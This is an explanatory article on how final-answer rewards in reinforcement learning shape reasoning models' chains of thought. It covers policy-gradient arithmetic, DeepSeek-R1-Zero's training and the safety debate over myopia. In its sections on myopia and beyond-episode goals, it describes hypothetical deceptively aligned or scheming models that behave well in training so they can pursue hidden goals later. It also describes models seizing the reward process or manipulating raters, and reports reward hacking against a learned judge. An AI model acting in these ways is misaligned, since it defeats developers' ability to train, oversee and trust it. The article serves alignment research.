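# Planning and self-correction in chains of thought trained only on final answers

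## How a reward for the final answer shapes every earlier step

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, often at length, before they answer. OpenAI's o1 made them widely known in late 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and a related model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in January 2025. In their working, the models check results, drop approaches that fail, and set themselves intermediate goals, much as a careful person would. Yet DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers, without constraining the reasoning.

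AI safety researchers, some of whom had hoped to build systems that never act for the sake of later results, care where this behaviour came from and whether it amounts to planning. It is not obvious how a reward for the last line of a response could change the first line, so this section starts with the training arithmetic.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce a response, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given the situation so far. The model is therefore a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers (parameters).

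Each token a language model writes depends on all the text before it, including what the model has just written. The model can therefore use the text before its answer, usually called the chain of thought, as scratch paper. Most reasoning models began as base models, which are language models that have learned only to predict text. Training adds up reward over an episode. For language models, an episode is normally one prompt and one complete response, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

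### Predicting text and scoring text

Base models learn from a fixed body of text, mostly written by people. At every position the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) recasts this as a reward scheme in which the one token that the text contains gets the maximum and all others are pushed down equally. The text sets the target, so the best a model can do is match its frequencies. Suppose that one human solution in ten, for some type of problem, opens with "let me check". A model that minimises the loss will give that opening a probability of 10%. It makes no difference to this number whether the solutions that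 open that way are right more often.

Reinforcement learning needs no reference text. The training program samples whole responses from the model, and a checker compares each final answer with the known one and returns a score, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert describes the cycle as sampling several answers to each question, taking gradient steps towards the correct ones, and repeating. A score that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome-only reward.

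The reward is a score by which the training program multiplies an update to the model. The word "reward" is a little misleading, because the model never receives the score as an input and has nothing to enjoy or collect.

### One score for every token

Let $x$ be the problem, $y$ a response of $T$ tokens, and $R(x,y)$ its score. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected score, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$. The gradient of $J$ is the direction of change in $\theta$ that raises $J$ fastest, and finding it takes two steps.

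First, the gradient of any probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This turns the gradient of an average into another average, which the program can estimate by sampling. Second, the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Write $g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the change in the parameters that would make token $t$ likelier in its place. The result is the policy-gradient formula:

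$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(x,y)\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T) \big].$$

$R(x,y)$ is outside the sum, so it multiplies every term. In practice, the program first subtracts a baseline from the reward, typically the average score of several responses to the same problem, so that better-than-average responses gain probability and worse ones lose it. This reduces noise in the gradient estimate without changing its expected value. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) writes in *ARCA* that the resulting number still applies uniformly to every token of the response.

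Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, gives every token in a response the same credit when no reward arrives before the last token. This is because the total reward still to come is the same at every position. In an example from *Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026), the filler phrase "Let me think" gets the same update as the calculation "23+45=68".

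How can so blunt a signal teach anything in particular? The answer lies in the averaging. Over many samples, the formula above equals

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ (Q_1 - V_1)\,g_1 + (Q_2 - V_2)\,g_2 + \dots + (Q_T - V_T)\,g_T \big],$$

where $V_t$ is the chance of a right answer given the text before token $t$, and $Q_t$ is the chance once the model has written that token. A filler phrase that leaves the odds where they were turns up in right and wrong responses alike, and its pushes cancel. A token that raises the odds gains probability on average, even when the payoff comes thousands of tokens later.

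Mishra and colleagues regard uniform credit as the main bottleneck for multi-step reasoning. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics and found that the gradients from a group of responses to one problem pointed in only about two independent directions, whether the group held two, four or eight responses. Khandoga and colleagues got faster learning and better accuracy by giving extra weight to the spans whose removal most lowered the probability of the answer. Both results are about efficiency, since uniform credit makes each update noisy and wasteful but does not change the average direction of the updates. Some algorithms, such as PPO, train a second network to estimate $V_t$ at each token and so give different tokens different credit, but that credit is also for reward still to come.

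### A worked example

Suppose a model can either answer a problem at once and be right 40% of the time, or write "let me check" first and be right 70% of the time. In human text on such problems, the writers check 10% of the time, so a model trained on that text by next-token prediction also checks 10% of the time.

Now switch to an outcome-only reward. If $p$ is the probability of checking, the expected score is

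$$J = 0.4(1-p) + 0.7p = 0.4 + 0.3p.$$

Let one parameter $\theta$ control $p$ through the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which turns any number into a probability. The slope of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = 0.3\,p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.1$ this comes to 0.027. It is positive, so checking grows.

The policy-gradient formula gives the same figure from sampled responses. The baseline is the average score at the start, 0.43. The derivative of a response's log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p = 0.9$ if the response checks and $-p = -0.1$ if it does not.

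| Response | How often | Score minus baseline | Push on $\theta$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, right | 0.07 | +0.57 | +0.9 | +0.0359 |
| Checks, wrong | 0.03 | −0.43 | +0.9 | −0.0116 |
| Answers at once, right | 0.36 | +0.57 | −0.1 | −0.0205 |
| Answers at once, wrong | 0.54 | −0.43 | −0.1 | +0.0232 |

The products add up to 0.027. Individual samples often push the model the wrong way, because a hasty answer that happens to be right makes haste more likely, and right answers without a check are five times as common as right answers after one. On average, training still makes checking more likely, because a larger share of checked answers are right.

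The single parameter in this model sets how often it writes three words. Training changes that parameter because of what happens after the words, even though the model contains no goal, forecast or representation of the coming answer. So if a model checks its work more often after training on an outcome reward, that is not by itself evidence that it looks ahead.

The factor $p(1-p)$ matters as much as the 0.3. At $p = 0$ the gradient is zero, however useful checking would be, because a model that never checks produces no checked answers to score. A sigmoid never quite reaches zero, but learning is slow when $p$ is close to it. If each update adds the exact gradient to $\theta$, the probability of checking takes about 90 updates to rise from 10% to 90%, but about 3,300 to rise from 0.1% to 10%.

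Sampling makes this worse, because a rare behaviour may not appear in any of the sampled responses. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) gives a general version of the result. For a behaviour with probability $\pi_b$, the expected size of the update is at most a constant times $\pi_b(1-\pi_b)$, and the chance that the behaviour appears in a group of $G$ responses is at most $G\pi_b$. DeepSeek drew 16 responses per question, so a behaviour with a 10% probability appears in 81% of groups, and one with a 0.1% probability appears in fewer than 2%.

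### When only immediate reward counts

Suppose the training program credited each token only with the reward given at that token. The words "let me check" would then receive no credit, because the reward comes with the answer. The gradient on $\theta$ would be zero at every value of $p$, so the rate of checking would stay at 10%, even though checking raises accuracy by 30 points. In a real network the same parameters serve many tokens, so updates to the answer could change the rate of checking by accident, but nothing would push that change in a useful direction. Safety researchers call this kind of training myopic.

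Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies the credit for a reward that comes $n$ tokens later by $\gamma^n$. Suppose that checking delays the answer by 100 tokens. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a checked answer is worth $0.7 \times 0.99^{100}$, or about 0.26, against 0.4 for answering at once, so training would eliminate checking. The two are equal when $\gamma$ is about 0.994. Lambert notes that implementations for language models usually set $\gamma$ to 1, which means no discounting, so a long deliberation doesn't reduce the credit for a correct answer.

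### The same effect in trained models

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) built a real counterpart of the checking example in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. The task was to compute parity, the product of a string of bits that are each +1 or −1. The training text mixed short solutions, which gave only the answer, with long ones, which wrote out the running product bit by bit. It is easy for a network to learn to write the long solutions but very hard for it to learn to give the answer directly.

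The models were first trained with next-token prediction on strings of 50 bits, with long solutions in 25% of the text. As the argument above predicts, they wrote long solutions about 25% of the time and got those right, and guessed on the rest. When made to always choose the most likely token, the models gave short answers and did no better than chance, even after millions of examples. After the researchers switched to reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from chance to 100% within far fewer training sequences, and the typical response grew from one token to 50.

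In the version they analyse mathematically, each round of training keeps only the correct responses and has the model imitate them. A long response is always right and a short one is right half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a long response. In the checking example, the same scheme would multiply the odds of checking by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, per round, and the probability of checking would pass 50% in the fourth round.

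In the hardest version of their multiplication task, with seven-digit numbers and working shown in 10% of the examples, the model did not learn the long method from the text in any of three runs, so reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify.

The toy example treats its 40% and 70% as fixed, which seems roughly right for pretrained models, at least at first. In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Li (2025) found that trained models shifted towards the reasoning patterns with the highest success rates, while the success rate within each pattern stayed mostly stable. But when Tsilivis and colleagues trained a Llama model on grade-school problems, the model first came to favour the worked solutions it had seen in fine-tuning, and later its accuracy kept rising while its responses stopped resembling those solutions. They suspect, reasonably,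 that it was by then drawing on its pretraining data.

When training concentrates a model on what works, the model can lose other solutions it used to find. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares a model trained by reinforcement learning with its own base model. On a puzzle called leg counting, the trained model solved 28% of questions in one attempt and the base model 4%. Given 1,024 attempts at each question, the base model reached 40% and the trained model only 30%. Similarly, in the checking example, direct answers all but disappear as $p$ nears 1, even on problems where only a direct answer would have worked.

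### Process rewards, and how pure "outcome-only" is

The main alternative to rewarding only the final answer is a process reward, which scores each reasoning step. The scoring is usually done by a second model trained on steps labeled, for example, correct, neutral or incorrect. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off between the two. Outcome rewards are reliable when the checker is, but they are sparse and don't directly show which steps helped. Process rewards are denser, but a learned judge can be biased, and a model in training can find ways to earn high scores without reasoning well, which is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek used no learned judge on reasoning tasks, either for final answers or for steps, citing reward hacking and the extra resources needed to retrain a judge.

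Process and outcome rewards also treat self-correction differently. Lambert points out that step labels tend to record whether a step is correct, which does not necessarily show whether the solution is on the right path. A typical process reward would therefore penalize a false start that the model later abandons, while an outcome reward would not, provided the final answer is right. However, if the training program also credits each step with the scores of all later steps, process rewards can still give an early step credit for what it makes possible.

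"Outcome-only" is an approximate description. The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero gave equal weight to accuracy and format, and the format part required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek also prompted the model to reason before answering, so training was left to shape only the content of the chain of thought.

A cap on response length also works as a penalty on long deliberation, because a response that hits the cap before it reaches an answer cannot earn the accuracy score. DeepSeek capped responses at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and at 65,536 after that. If a cap cut off half of the checked responses in the example, the success rate of checking would fall from 70% to 35%, below the 40% for answering at once, and training would reduce checking. Some developers also add an explicit penalty for length.

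The choice of problems affects how quickly the model learns and partly determines which reasoning habits are rewarded. When every sampled response to a problem fails, all the scores equal their average and the gradient is exactly zero, as *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) shows for GRPO. The same holds when every response succeeds. Many teams therefore filter their problems in advance, keeping those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, according to Lambert's summary. On problems easy enough to answer correctly at a glance, checking adds nothing and the 0.3 in the example shrinks towards zero.

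Some training runs include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which keeps every behaviour near its old frequency, though many developers of reasoning models have dropped it. For DeepSeek-R1, the more polished counterpart of R1-Zero, DeepSeek scored one feature of the chain of thought directly, the share of its words in the target language. This made the reasoning easier to read and the model slightly worse at its tasks.

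## What the safety argument from myopia claims and rules out

Myopic training would never have taught the model in the checking example to check its work. Some safety researchers thought that losing such abilities might be acceptable, because a system that never works towards later results should also never deceive its developers for a later advantage. They were specifically worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal that its developers did not intend, understands that it is in training, and behaves well so that training does not change the goal. It then pursues the goal once it is free to act.

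In this kind of deception, a model passes up chances to pursue its own goal during training so that it can pursue that goal after training ends. An agent that does not value anything that happens later has no reason to do this. If developers could build such agents, which researchers call myopic, or verify that a given model is one, they could rule out the motive for this kind of deception.

*Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) gives the example of an agent that imitates a human and cares only about how good its present imitation is. Such an agent would never give the person a simple plan today to make them easier to imitate tomorrow. But myopia doesn't make an agent competent. An imitator that sees someone buy paperclips and wrongly infers that people want as many as possible could do great harm without looking ahead for its own benefit.

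### The button

To make the argument precise, Xu and Hubinger imagine an agent with a button. Pressing it gives the agent a reward of +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. They assume the agent's own aim is to maximize reward.

Suppose the agent multiplies the next episode's reward by a factor $\gamma$. Pressing is then worth $1 - 10\gamma$, so the agent presses if $\gamma$ is below 0.1. A fully myopic agent has $\gamma = 0$ and always presses. From the second episode on, it collects 1 − 10 = −9 every time, while an agent that never presses collects 0. But refraining is the counterpart of deception, because it gives up reward now for more reward later, so the safe agent here is the one that keeps pressing.

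A reader of the post objected that an action in one episode should not affect the reward in another. The reply was that the example breaks this rule on purpose. As long as episodes are independent, an agent that cares about the next episode will behave the same as one that doesn't, and both will get the same scores. Similarly, when a reasoning model is trained on mathematics problems, its answer to one problem does not change how the checker scores the next, so we can't tell from its scores whether it cares what happens after the episode.

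Even an agent with $\gamma = 0$ might not press the button. Suppose it knows that the agents in other episodes reason as it does, and it treats its own choice as evidence about theirs, a style of reasoning philosophers call superrationality. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it ends up with −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and it ends up with 0. So refraining looks 9 points better, even counting only the current episode's reward.

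Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. In a variant of the button example, the −10 falls on every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it has reached. If it puts the chance of being past step 1,000 above 10%, it has a purely selfish and immediate reason not to press the button. A model that cannot tell whether it is in training or in use is in a similar position.

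The more basic gap is that a myopic agent's immediate goal could be not to press the button. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so myopia alone never guarantees safety. The troublesome case would be a model whose immediate goal is to do well in training. Xu and Hubinger consider this unlikely in practice, because that goal is more complicated than most training goals and they see no way for training to reach it through steadily improving scores.

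The proposed remedy for the other two problems is a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, under which an agent always betrays its own copies and never doubts where or when it is. One commenter thought that instilling such specific beliefs would be about as hard as aligning the model. Another pointed out that policy-gradient training already pushes in the desired direction. It reinforces an action based on the reward that follows within the episode, so pressing becomes more likely regardless of what the agent's predecessors did. This protection is lost if developers select among whole models by their total reward over many episodes, because the models that refrain from pressing will then score highest.

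### Training and cognition

The argument is about how an agent thinks. Xu and Hubinger call the property they want myopic cognition and distinguish it from myopic training, which might produce it but does not ensure it. They concede that nobody has precisely defined myopic cognition.

Non-myopic training does not always produce a model that looks ahead, since training in the checking example was not myopic, yet the model forecast nothing. Training could also score every action on its immediate result and still produce a model with distant aims, if pursuing those aims also happened to score well at each step. Developers therefore cannot infer a model's horizon from the reward scheme. A commenter on the post went further, calling it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to make a model myopic through behavioural incentives alone, and favoured working on the model's internal mechanisms instead.

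### Three meanings of "myopic"

Some of the disagreement about language models comes from the word itself. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) separates three properties.

Cognitive myopia means not considering the future at all. Next-token prediction does not encourage this, because the future is often useful for predicting the present. A model can better predict the next move in a chess game if it works out how the opponent will respond several moves on. Even the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that comes after it.

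Value myopia means placing no value on later results, so for a predictor, only the accuracy of the next prediction would count. The training loss for base models has a separate term for every token, which seems to fit this definition. But language models are transformers, in which the computation at each position can use results from earlier positions. When training improves the prediction of token 50, it also adjusts the computations at token 10 that token 50 uses.

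A commenter on the post gave a small model of this. Let a network predict $z_1$ from $x$, and then $z_2$ from $x$ and $z_1$. A shared component $f$ processes $x$, and separate components $g_1$ and $g_2$ make the two predictions. Training minimizes

$$\ell\big(z_1,\; g_1(f(x))\big) + \ell\big(z_2,\; g_2(f(x), z_1)\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error of a prediction. The component $g_1$ appears only in the first term, so training gives it no reason to help with $z_2$. The shared component $f$ appears in both. If $f$ is too small to serve both predictions perfectly, training will trade some accuracy on $z_1$ for accuracy on $z_2$. The trade arises only because capacity is limited, and a network with capacity to spare would not need to make it.

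Trained models seem to prepare for later tokens. When the words "The Eiffel Tower" appear, a model immediately starts retrieving the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". *How LLMs are and are not myopic* also compares, in informal experiments, four ordinary transformers with four that blocked training signals from passing back to earlier positions. The blocked models did almost as well as the ordinary ones at 117 million parameters, but fell further behind as size increased to 1.5 billion. The post gives no figures and calls the experiments preliminary, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

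The remaining property, consequence-blindness, means choosing outputs without regard to their effect on what happens later. Next-token prediction does have this property, because the model's predictions can't change the training text. In the formula above, $g_2$ receives the true $z_1$ from the data, whatever $g_1$ predicted.

Suppose half the texts in a corpus open with word A, which is always followed by the same word, and half open with word B, which is followed by any of eight words with equal odds. Texts that open with A are easier to predict, but raising the probability of A above 50% only increases the model's loss. At 90%, its average loss on the first word is 1.20 instead of 0.69, and its loss on the second word is unchanged.

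*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) also uses "myopic" in this sense, to describe a predictor that makes each output the best prediction possible and does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier. Its description of pretraining as highly myopic is therefore compatible with the claim in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* that pretraining is not value-myopic.

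A consequence-blind model has no instrumental reason to gather resources or resist shutdown, but it may still write plans to do both. If it is good at predicting ambitious people, it will write the plans they would write. These plans serve the goals of the character it is predicting, and they will have real effects if someone carries them out.

### When the model writes its own training text

The case for consequence-blindness rests on text that exists before the model predicts it. Training on the model's own samples removes that condition.

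Now suppose the model writes the first of the two opening words itself. The second word follows with the same odds as before, and the training program rewards the model for predicting it correctly. A model that opens with A half the time predicts the second word correctly in at most 56% of cases, while one that always opens with A is right every time. Training will push the probability of A towards 100%, because writing A makes the second word easier to predict.

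Outcome-only reward credits each token, on average, with its effect on the chance of a right answer. Within a response, the training objective therefore depends on the consequences of each token, whether or not the trained model takes consequences into account.

Milder versions of the practice raise the same problem. Developers can train a model to imitate only its own correct responses, as Tsilivis and colleagues did in their analysis. Each update then looks like ordinary next-token prediction, but the developers have selected the text because it led to a correct answer. Hubinger and colleagues expect fine-tuning on high-reward samples to be essentially the same as a reinforcement learning update.

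The case is less clear if nobody filters the samples. A model that predicts text by systems like itself is partly predicting its own behaviour, and several predictions could each be correct if the model made them. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* leaves open what such a model should output and how the training would affect it. The issue also arises outside reinforcement learning, since the web text used for pretraining contains a growing share of model output.

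### From the next token to beyond the episode

A model can look ahead by different distances, and arguments about myopia often shift from one to another. The shortest horizon is the next token, and a model with this horizon gives no weight to anything after it. A longer horizon covers the whole response, which for a reasoning model includes the chain of thought and the answer. The next covers the episode, and the longest extends beyond the episode to such things as the next problem, the next parameter update, and the model's eventual use.

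In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, each episode was a single response. When a model works as an agent, an episode contains several responses, because the model calls tools, reads the results and writes more responses before it is scored. Training may then reinforce an action in the first response because of a success many responses later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives no direct credit for anything that happens after the episode. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the end of the episode to distinguish types of model that could all score well in the same training. If training rewards collecting gold coins, one model might want gold coins. Another might want gold objects in general, and look the same because coins were the only gold objects in training. A third might want the reward itself, within the episode. A fourth, which he calls a schemer, understands the training and collects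 coins as part of a strategy to gain power for itself or other AIs later. In his account, the motive for scheming is a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal about what happens after the episode ends.

Carlsmith expects a model that seeks only the episode's reward to seize control of the reward process if it can. But such a model has less reason than a schemer to hide its goal. If harmful behaviour earns reward in an episode and the model has good evidence of this, it should behave harmfully. Carlsmith calls this an honest test, because revealing its goal really is the model's best option. A schemer might still conceal its goal, because that goal lies outside the episode. Carlsmith adds that real models may mix these motives.

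A plan can also extend further into the future than the motive behind it. In Carlsmith's example, someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but can't work out how, so they ask an AI for each next step. The AI cares only about the reward it gets for the step it has just proposed. If the person can recognize good steps without being able to invent them, the AI's best way to earn that reward is to propose steps that lead to the money, which requires a plan spanning a year. Carlsmith grants that people could fairly easily turn such a system into a dangerous long-term optimizer, and that its overseer may fail to spot bad steps.

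A chain of thought that sets out a long plan is therefore weak evidence of a long-term goal. But developers often want models to pursue long-term goals, and Carlsmith thinks that training them to do so makes beyond-episode goals more likely, whether the training uses long episodes or short ones that reward long-range optimization. Even ordinary safety training does this to some extent. Developers want a model to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb would go off ten years later, so they use short conversations to teach it concern for a distant result.

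### Did reinforcement learning remove a safety property?

Before reasoning models, this dispute was mostly about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly.

Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons to think prediction is safe. A deceptive model has to care about something in the future, which pretraining does not directly encourage, so producing one would take an extra step in training. Deception also requires a model to understand its own situation, and pretraining gives it little reason to do so, at least early on.

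Hubinger and colleagues think pretrained models already have machinery for long-term optimization, because people plan far ahead and a good predictor of people needs it. They fear that reinforcement learning will repurpose this machinery. A model that developers reward for helpfulness may begin by predicting a very helpful person. Further training could then remove everything about that person except the search for outcomes that score well, and the model would use this search to choose its own outputs. They consider it plausible but uncertain that a model is still a predictor after RLHF.

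In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his earlier work on RLHF at OpenAI. He thinks RLHF is probably no less safe than imitation when the resulting models are equally useful, though he calls the question complicated. He suspects that the differences are small and that only experiments will settle the question.

In an online exchange with a researcher who had worked on RLHF, one participant argued that RLHF had destroyed a valuable myopia that the GPT models had by default. The researcher replied that GPT has the kind of myopia relevant to deceptive alignment to the same degree as RLHF models. He said that RLHF roughly teaches a model to predict what comes next in a high-reward response, except that below-average responses count negatively, while GPT predicts text that people wrote to achieve their own ends. In his view, both therefore learn to produce goal-directed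 behaviour. Another participant asked why anyone should expect a model to think myopically when it was trained on text by people who don't.

His opponents found the difference obvious. If every human makes the same poor move in a game, an imitator will keep making it, while a model rewarded for winning will drop it once it learns the game well enough. The researcher accepted this, and also that RLHF could eventually produce outputs that manipulate the people who rate them. He denied that either point bears on deceptive alignment. He argued that a model that optimizes over a single episode would be acceptable, and that the danger is a model that pursues a much later goal and performs well in the meantime. Such a model could earn high rewards in order to survive training, but it could equally make accurate predictions for the same reason.

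Both sides seem right, one about effects within a response and the other about effects beyond the episode. Within a response, reinforcement learning removes the myopia of the prediction objective, which never credits a token for its effects. It is much less clear that this matters for deception. Beam search, which generates text by comparing several continuations before committing to one, also makes a language model less short-sighted within a sentence, but hardly anyone would expect it to make the model scheme. Neither pretraining nor outcome-only reward directly credits results beyond the episode, so the main question is which is more likely to produce, as a by-product, a goal that extends beyond the episode.

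### How a long-term goal could arise anyway

A model could come to act on long-range goals most directly through imitation. If it learns to write as a person with long-range ambitions, it may go on acting as that person, and this can happen after pretraining alone.

Training that favours simple goals could also give a model long-term ones. "Collect stamps" is simpler than "collect stamps until midnight", so such training may drop the deadline. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this pressure is weaker for prediction than for most tasks, because predicting the next token is a very simple goal for a model that already understands the world. "Satisfy human preferences" is much harder to specify, so a simple long-term goal has more of an advantage over it.

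Developers sometimes train several models and keep those that do best over many episodes. This selection depends on results in later episodes, even though each model's own updates may not. Krueger and colleagues found in small experiments that adding such an outer loop of selection sometimes produced models that sacrificed present reward for future reward. A company that tries many training settings and keeps the best result is selecting in a similar but weaker way, and it is unclear whether this selection is strong enough to matter.

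A score may contain a forecast. Suppose a programmer rates each feature by how many users they expect it to attract. A model that learns to predict those ratings may learn to predict user growth and to choose features that increase it, even though each rating is given immediately. Richard Ngo has raised this objection to training on human approval. Comparing a mathematical answer with the known one involves no forecast, so the objection does not apply to training like R1-Zero's.

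A model with only immediate goals could also act for the future as part of a bargain, by accepting a benefit now in exchange for a service later. Training that rewards only immediate results would discourage any bargain that made those results worse.

Finally, training might favour a long-term goal because such a goal leads to deception. Suppose a model's goal is to collect only blue stamps, but training rewards stamps of every colour. If the goal covers only the present, the model passes up other stamps and scores poorly. If the goal extended indefinitely into the future, the model might collect every colour during training to keep its goal and pursue it later. That would raise its score, and an update that extends the goal over time may be easier to find than one that corrects it.

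A good objection to this argument is that a model whose horizon has grown only slightly gains nothing from deception, because the benefit is still too far off, and its new concern for later outcomes competes with present reward. Gradual training should therefore shorten the horizon again before it is long enough for the model to benefit from deception. The argument works only if training can skip this intermediate stage, or if a long horizon arises for some other reason.

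### What would count as evidence

A chain of thought that mentions later steps or future benefits is only weak evidence against myopia, since the model learned from text in which people mention such things. Prediction alone can also steer text away from certain outcomes. If a prompt describes a dialogue in which the assistant never says anything offensive, an accurate predictor will avoid even a harmless opening that tends to lead to an insult, because such openings are rare in dialogues that fit the description.

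A better test of foresight is to change what an output will lead to while keeping everything else as similar as possible. The change should be one that training never included, because a habit that was reliably rewarded in training can look like foresight. A model that works out consequences can adjust to the new ones immediately, while a habit will persist until new rewards alter it.

The table gives, for each limit on how far a model looks, an observation that would count against each kind of myopia.

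| Supposed limit | Against cognitive myopia | Against value myopia | Against consequence-blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token | The network's state at one token encodes a later step, and altering that state changes the step | The model accepts a worse prediction or choice at one token for a better answer later | The model checks its work less when it learns that its notes will vanish before it answers |
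| The response | The model forecasts what a tool or user will send back and prepares for it | The model gives a weaker response now to do better later in the episode | The model gathers information only if a later response can use it |
| The episode | The model works out how its answer will affect later training or use, and its answer depends on the result | The model gives up reward in this episode for a gain afterwards, as when it leaves the button alone | The model acts differently when only events after the episode change |

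Evidence about one kind of myopia does not carry over to the others. A model may predict the noun "orangutan" only to choose "an" correctly now, which is evidence against cognitive myopia but not against value myopia. Concern for the final answer also does not imply concern for the next episode.

The bottom row is the hardest to test. If a model behaves worse after learning that nobody will score an episode, it may be pursuing only the reward for that episode, which is no longer available. An experimenter would have to keep the reward within the episode fixed and vary what happens afterward. The model would also have to believe what it is told about what happens afterward, and Carlsmith warns that it could be difficult to convince if developers have deceived it in other tests.

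## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the growth of reflection under a right-or-wrong reward

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero in nearly the same way as the model in the worked example of checking, which had one parameter and one habit to learn. R1-Zero had 671 billion parameters and began with the habits it had picked up from its training text. DeepSeek recorded how the model's writing changed over 10,400 training steps.

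### The model, the prompt and the questions

The base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Developers normally fine-tuned a base model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage so that it could observe how the model changed without demonstrations. However, V3-Base already reflected on its work occasionally, and its web training text included some output from other AI models.

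A base model continues text, so it answers a question only if an answer is a likely continuation. DeepSeek therefore inserted each question into a short template, which *DeepSeek-R1* prints in full. The template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant who first thinks the problem through "in the mind" and then replies, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. DeepSeek deliberately left out any advice about checking, reflecting or trying a second method, so that any reflection that developed would not simply be the model following instructions.

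The questions came from four areas. About 26,000 were mathematics problems, from regional contests up to international olympiads, with a number, an expression or an equation as the answer. A program compared the model's answer with the reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek excluded proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Another 25,000 were programming tasks, which a program scored by running the code against tests. The rest were 15,000 logic problems and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. The reward was noisier for the multiple-choice questions because a guess among four options is correct a quarter of the time, whatever reasoning came before it.

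The other part of the reward was for following the format. Once every response follows it, this part adds the same amount to each and no longer affects which ones training favours.

DeepSeek avoided learned judges because it feared reward hacking, and it later found some evidence for that fear. When it used a learned model of helpfulness to train R1, that model's scores kept rising while R1's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek had also tried process rewards, but found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to decide whether an intermediate step was correct.

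DeepSeek also tried and abandoned Monte Carlo tree search, a method that helped the program AlphaGo win at Go. In this method, a search program explores many possible continuations, and a second model estimates how promising each one is. Text can branch in vastly more ways than a board game, so DeepSeek limited the branching, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The second model was also difficult to train. R1-Zero therefore had no search program around it and could explore alternatives only in its own chain of thought.

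### Sixteen answers to one question

At each training step, DeepSeek took 32 questions and sampled 16 responses to each. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), grades every response against the other 15. If $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})},$$

where std is the standard deviation. The advantage is the number by which training multiplies the push on every token in that response.

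Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 keep the format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each right answer gets 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58.

If the word "wait" appears in two of the right responses and three of the wrong ones, its pushes add up to 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +1.73. The word gains probability even though most of the responses containing it were wrong, because 40% of those responses were right, compared with 25% of the whole group.

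Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the push depend on how hard the question is.

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A group's only success gets more than twice the weight of each success in a group with four. Without the division, the two would have similar weights (0.94 and 0.75). If only one response answers a hard question correctly, and it does so by starting over, training strongly reinforces the decision to start over.

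DeepSeek sampled 8,192 responses at a time and used them for 16 successive updates. By the later updates, the model was no longer quite the one that had written the responses. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_i$ of the response's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. The quantity that training tries to raise is the average over the group of

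$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}.$$

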